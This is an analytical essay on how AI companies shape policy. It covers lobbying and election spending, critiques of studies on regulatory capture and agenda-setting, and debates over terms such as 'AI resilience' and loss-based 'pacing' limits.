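Lobbying is easier to count than influence over the words policy uses. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered that year were with industry. "Industry" here includes many firms that don't develop frontier models, and some of them wanted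 developers to bear more of the regulation.

In the 2026 elections, people from rival developers paid for opposing campaigns. Leading the Future, the fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. In New York, Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written the state's frontier AI law, while groups allied with Public First Action supported him.

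These donors are hard to describe as one agenda setter. OpenAI itself gave nothing to Leading the Future, so its president's donations don't necessarily reflect what the company wanted. Some advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for the software company Palantir and hardly mentioned AI policy. Such spending may affect who writes the next definition, but it doesn't spread anyone's idea of safety. The two sides also fought over how strictly to regulate frontier models, and neither made discrimination or liability for everyday harms its main issue.

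### What studies of influence have found

Three studies have looked at the industry's influence on policy more systematically. Their methods differ, and their evidence is weaker than their headline numbers suggest.

#### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way companies influence policy. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academics in 10.

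The examples of agenda-setting included companies telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and running workshops on which risks matter. One expert complained that attention to generated text and images lets policing and military uses go unnoticed. Another complained that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. A third, from a think tank, said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, which proved a good prediction of SB 53 19 months later.

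Wei and colleagues showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms, including agenda-setting, before asking which ones mattered. The figure of 15 out of 17 therefore partly reflects how plausible the idea sounds to people who follow AI policy. Most of the experts also did not think industry had captured American policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of those three doubted it. The opinions of 17 experts are limited evidence, but they support the displacement argument over the entry-barrier argument.

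One expert expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. According to the notes in *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, has since gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has gone to OpenAI. Two other contributors went to Coefficient Giving, and one to the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. They moved after doing the work, so their new employers can't have directed it, though the prospect of such a job might influence the next group of experts.

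#### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for the third face of power in six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. She coded short passages from about 15 hours of testimony by theme, using Lukes's book as a guide. She found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies building it serve American values. She argues that these beliefs made slowing AI down look impossible and drew attention away from existing harms.

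Her best example is about AI's benefits. In the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't. In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Leach also quotes NVIDIA's William Dally as saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker making the same comparison. But Booker made it before Dally did, at the first hearing, and Dally spoke at the third, four months later. Both men were using a cliché, and shared beliefs don't show who got them from whom.

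The witness list is also less one-sided than the paper claims. The paper says that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but its appendix lists 21. Eight of these worked only for technology companies, and the total reaches ten only by including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics known for criticising the industry or warning about its products. Only Altman and Amodei ran companies whose main business was frontier models. Three of the others ran start-ups working on synthetic voices or detecting fakes, and they spoke at the hearing on election deepfakes.

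#### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation. They then coded 100 news articles by hand, 25 to test the list and 75 from Reuters. The articles were published around the time of four events: the final negotiations over the European AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of capture. The most common were attempts to shape the discussion and evasion of existing law, such as copyright and privacy law. The companies usually argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest is at stake.

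Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and say it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They repeat in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they can't show a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. Each instance comes from a journalist's report, so quiet methods hardly appear and public statements appear often. The study also doesn't count what campaigners, unions or safety groups did at the same events. The most interesting result is that the three most common arguments all oppose regulation in general. If companies steered policy mainly by talking about catastrophe, we would expect other arguments to be more common.

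#### What companies tell regulators

A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence against the view that companies win by flooding officials with technical material. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from American federal agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

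Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not how industry captures regulators. The word "alone" matters because an agency asks for comments after it has decided what to ask about. A company that had helped choose the question would have little need for the agency to cite its comments. The study also treats business as a single group, so it can't show whether frontier developers behave differently from banks or hospitals.

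### Is "AI resilience" next?

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its foundation promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". OpenAI compared AI resilience to the industry that developed to protect people on the internet. Outside groups are now receiving grants under that name. If the phrase followed the path of "frontier AI", a government would soon define it much as OpenAI does and build a programme or law around it.

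The word "resilience" is a poor guide, because so many people already use it. In early 2024, experts in three of Wei and colleagues' interviews named resilience as a goal of AI regulation, and none of them worked for a developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* had a main author from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The New Delhi summit had a working group on "resilience, innovation and efficiency", but it was concerned with AI that needs less energy and computing. Neither SB 53 nor the European code makes resilience a legal category. A law that does would be worth watching for, because resilience is largely work for hospitals, schools, software companies and governments, and a law built around it could require less of developers than one built around safety.

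"Pacing" looks closer to becoming law. It became prominent with the employees' statement of July 2026, and Amodei has since written about how to do it. Cimino said these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language". Developers are meanwhile discussing what to measure. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

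Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own figures and warned of drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so companies could still use it to make their models more capable under a limit on loss alone. Outsiders would also find such a limit hard to check, as they already do with the line at 10^26. Both men were open about the problem and shared data that companies usually keep secret. But if a legislature ever writes a speed limit for AI in terms of loss, the measure will have come from two articles that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published within about a month of each other.
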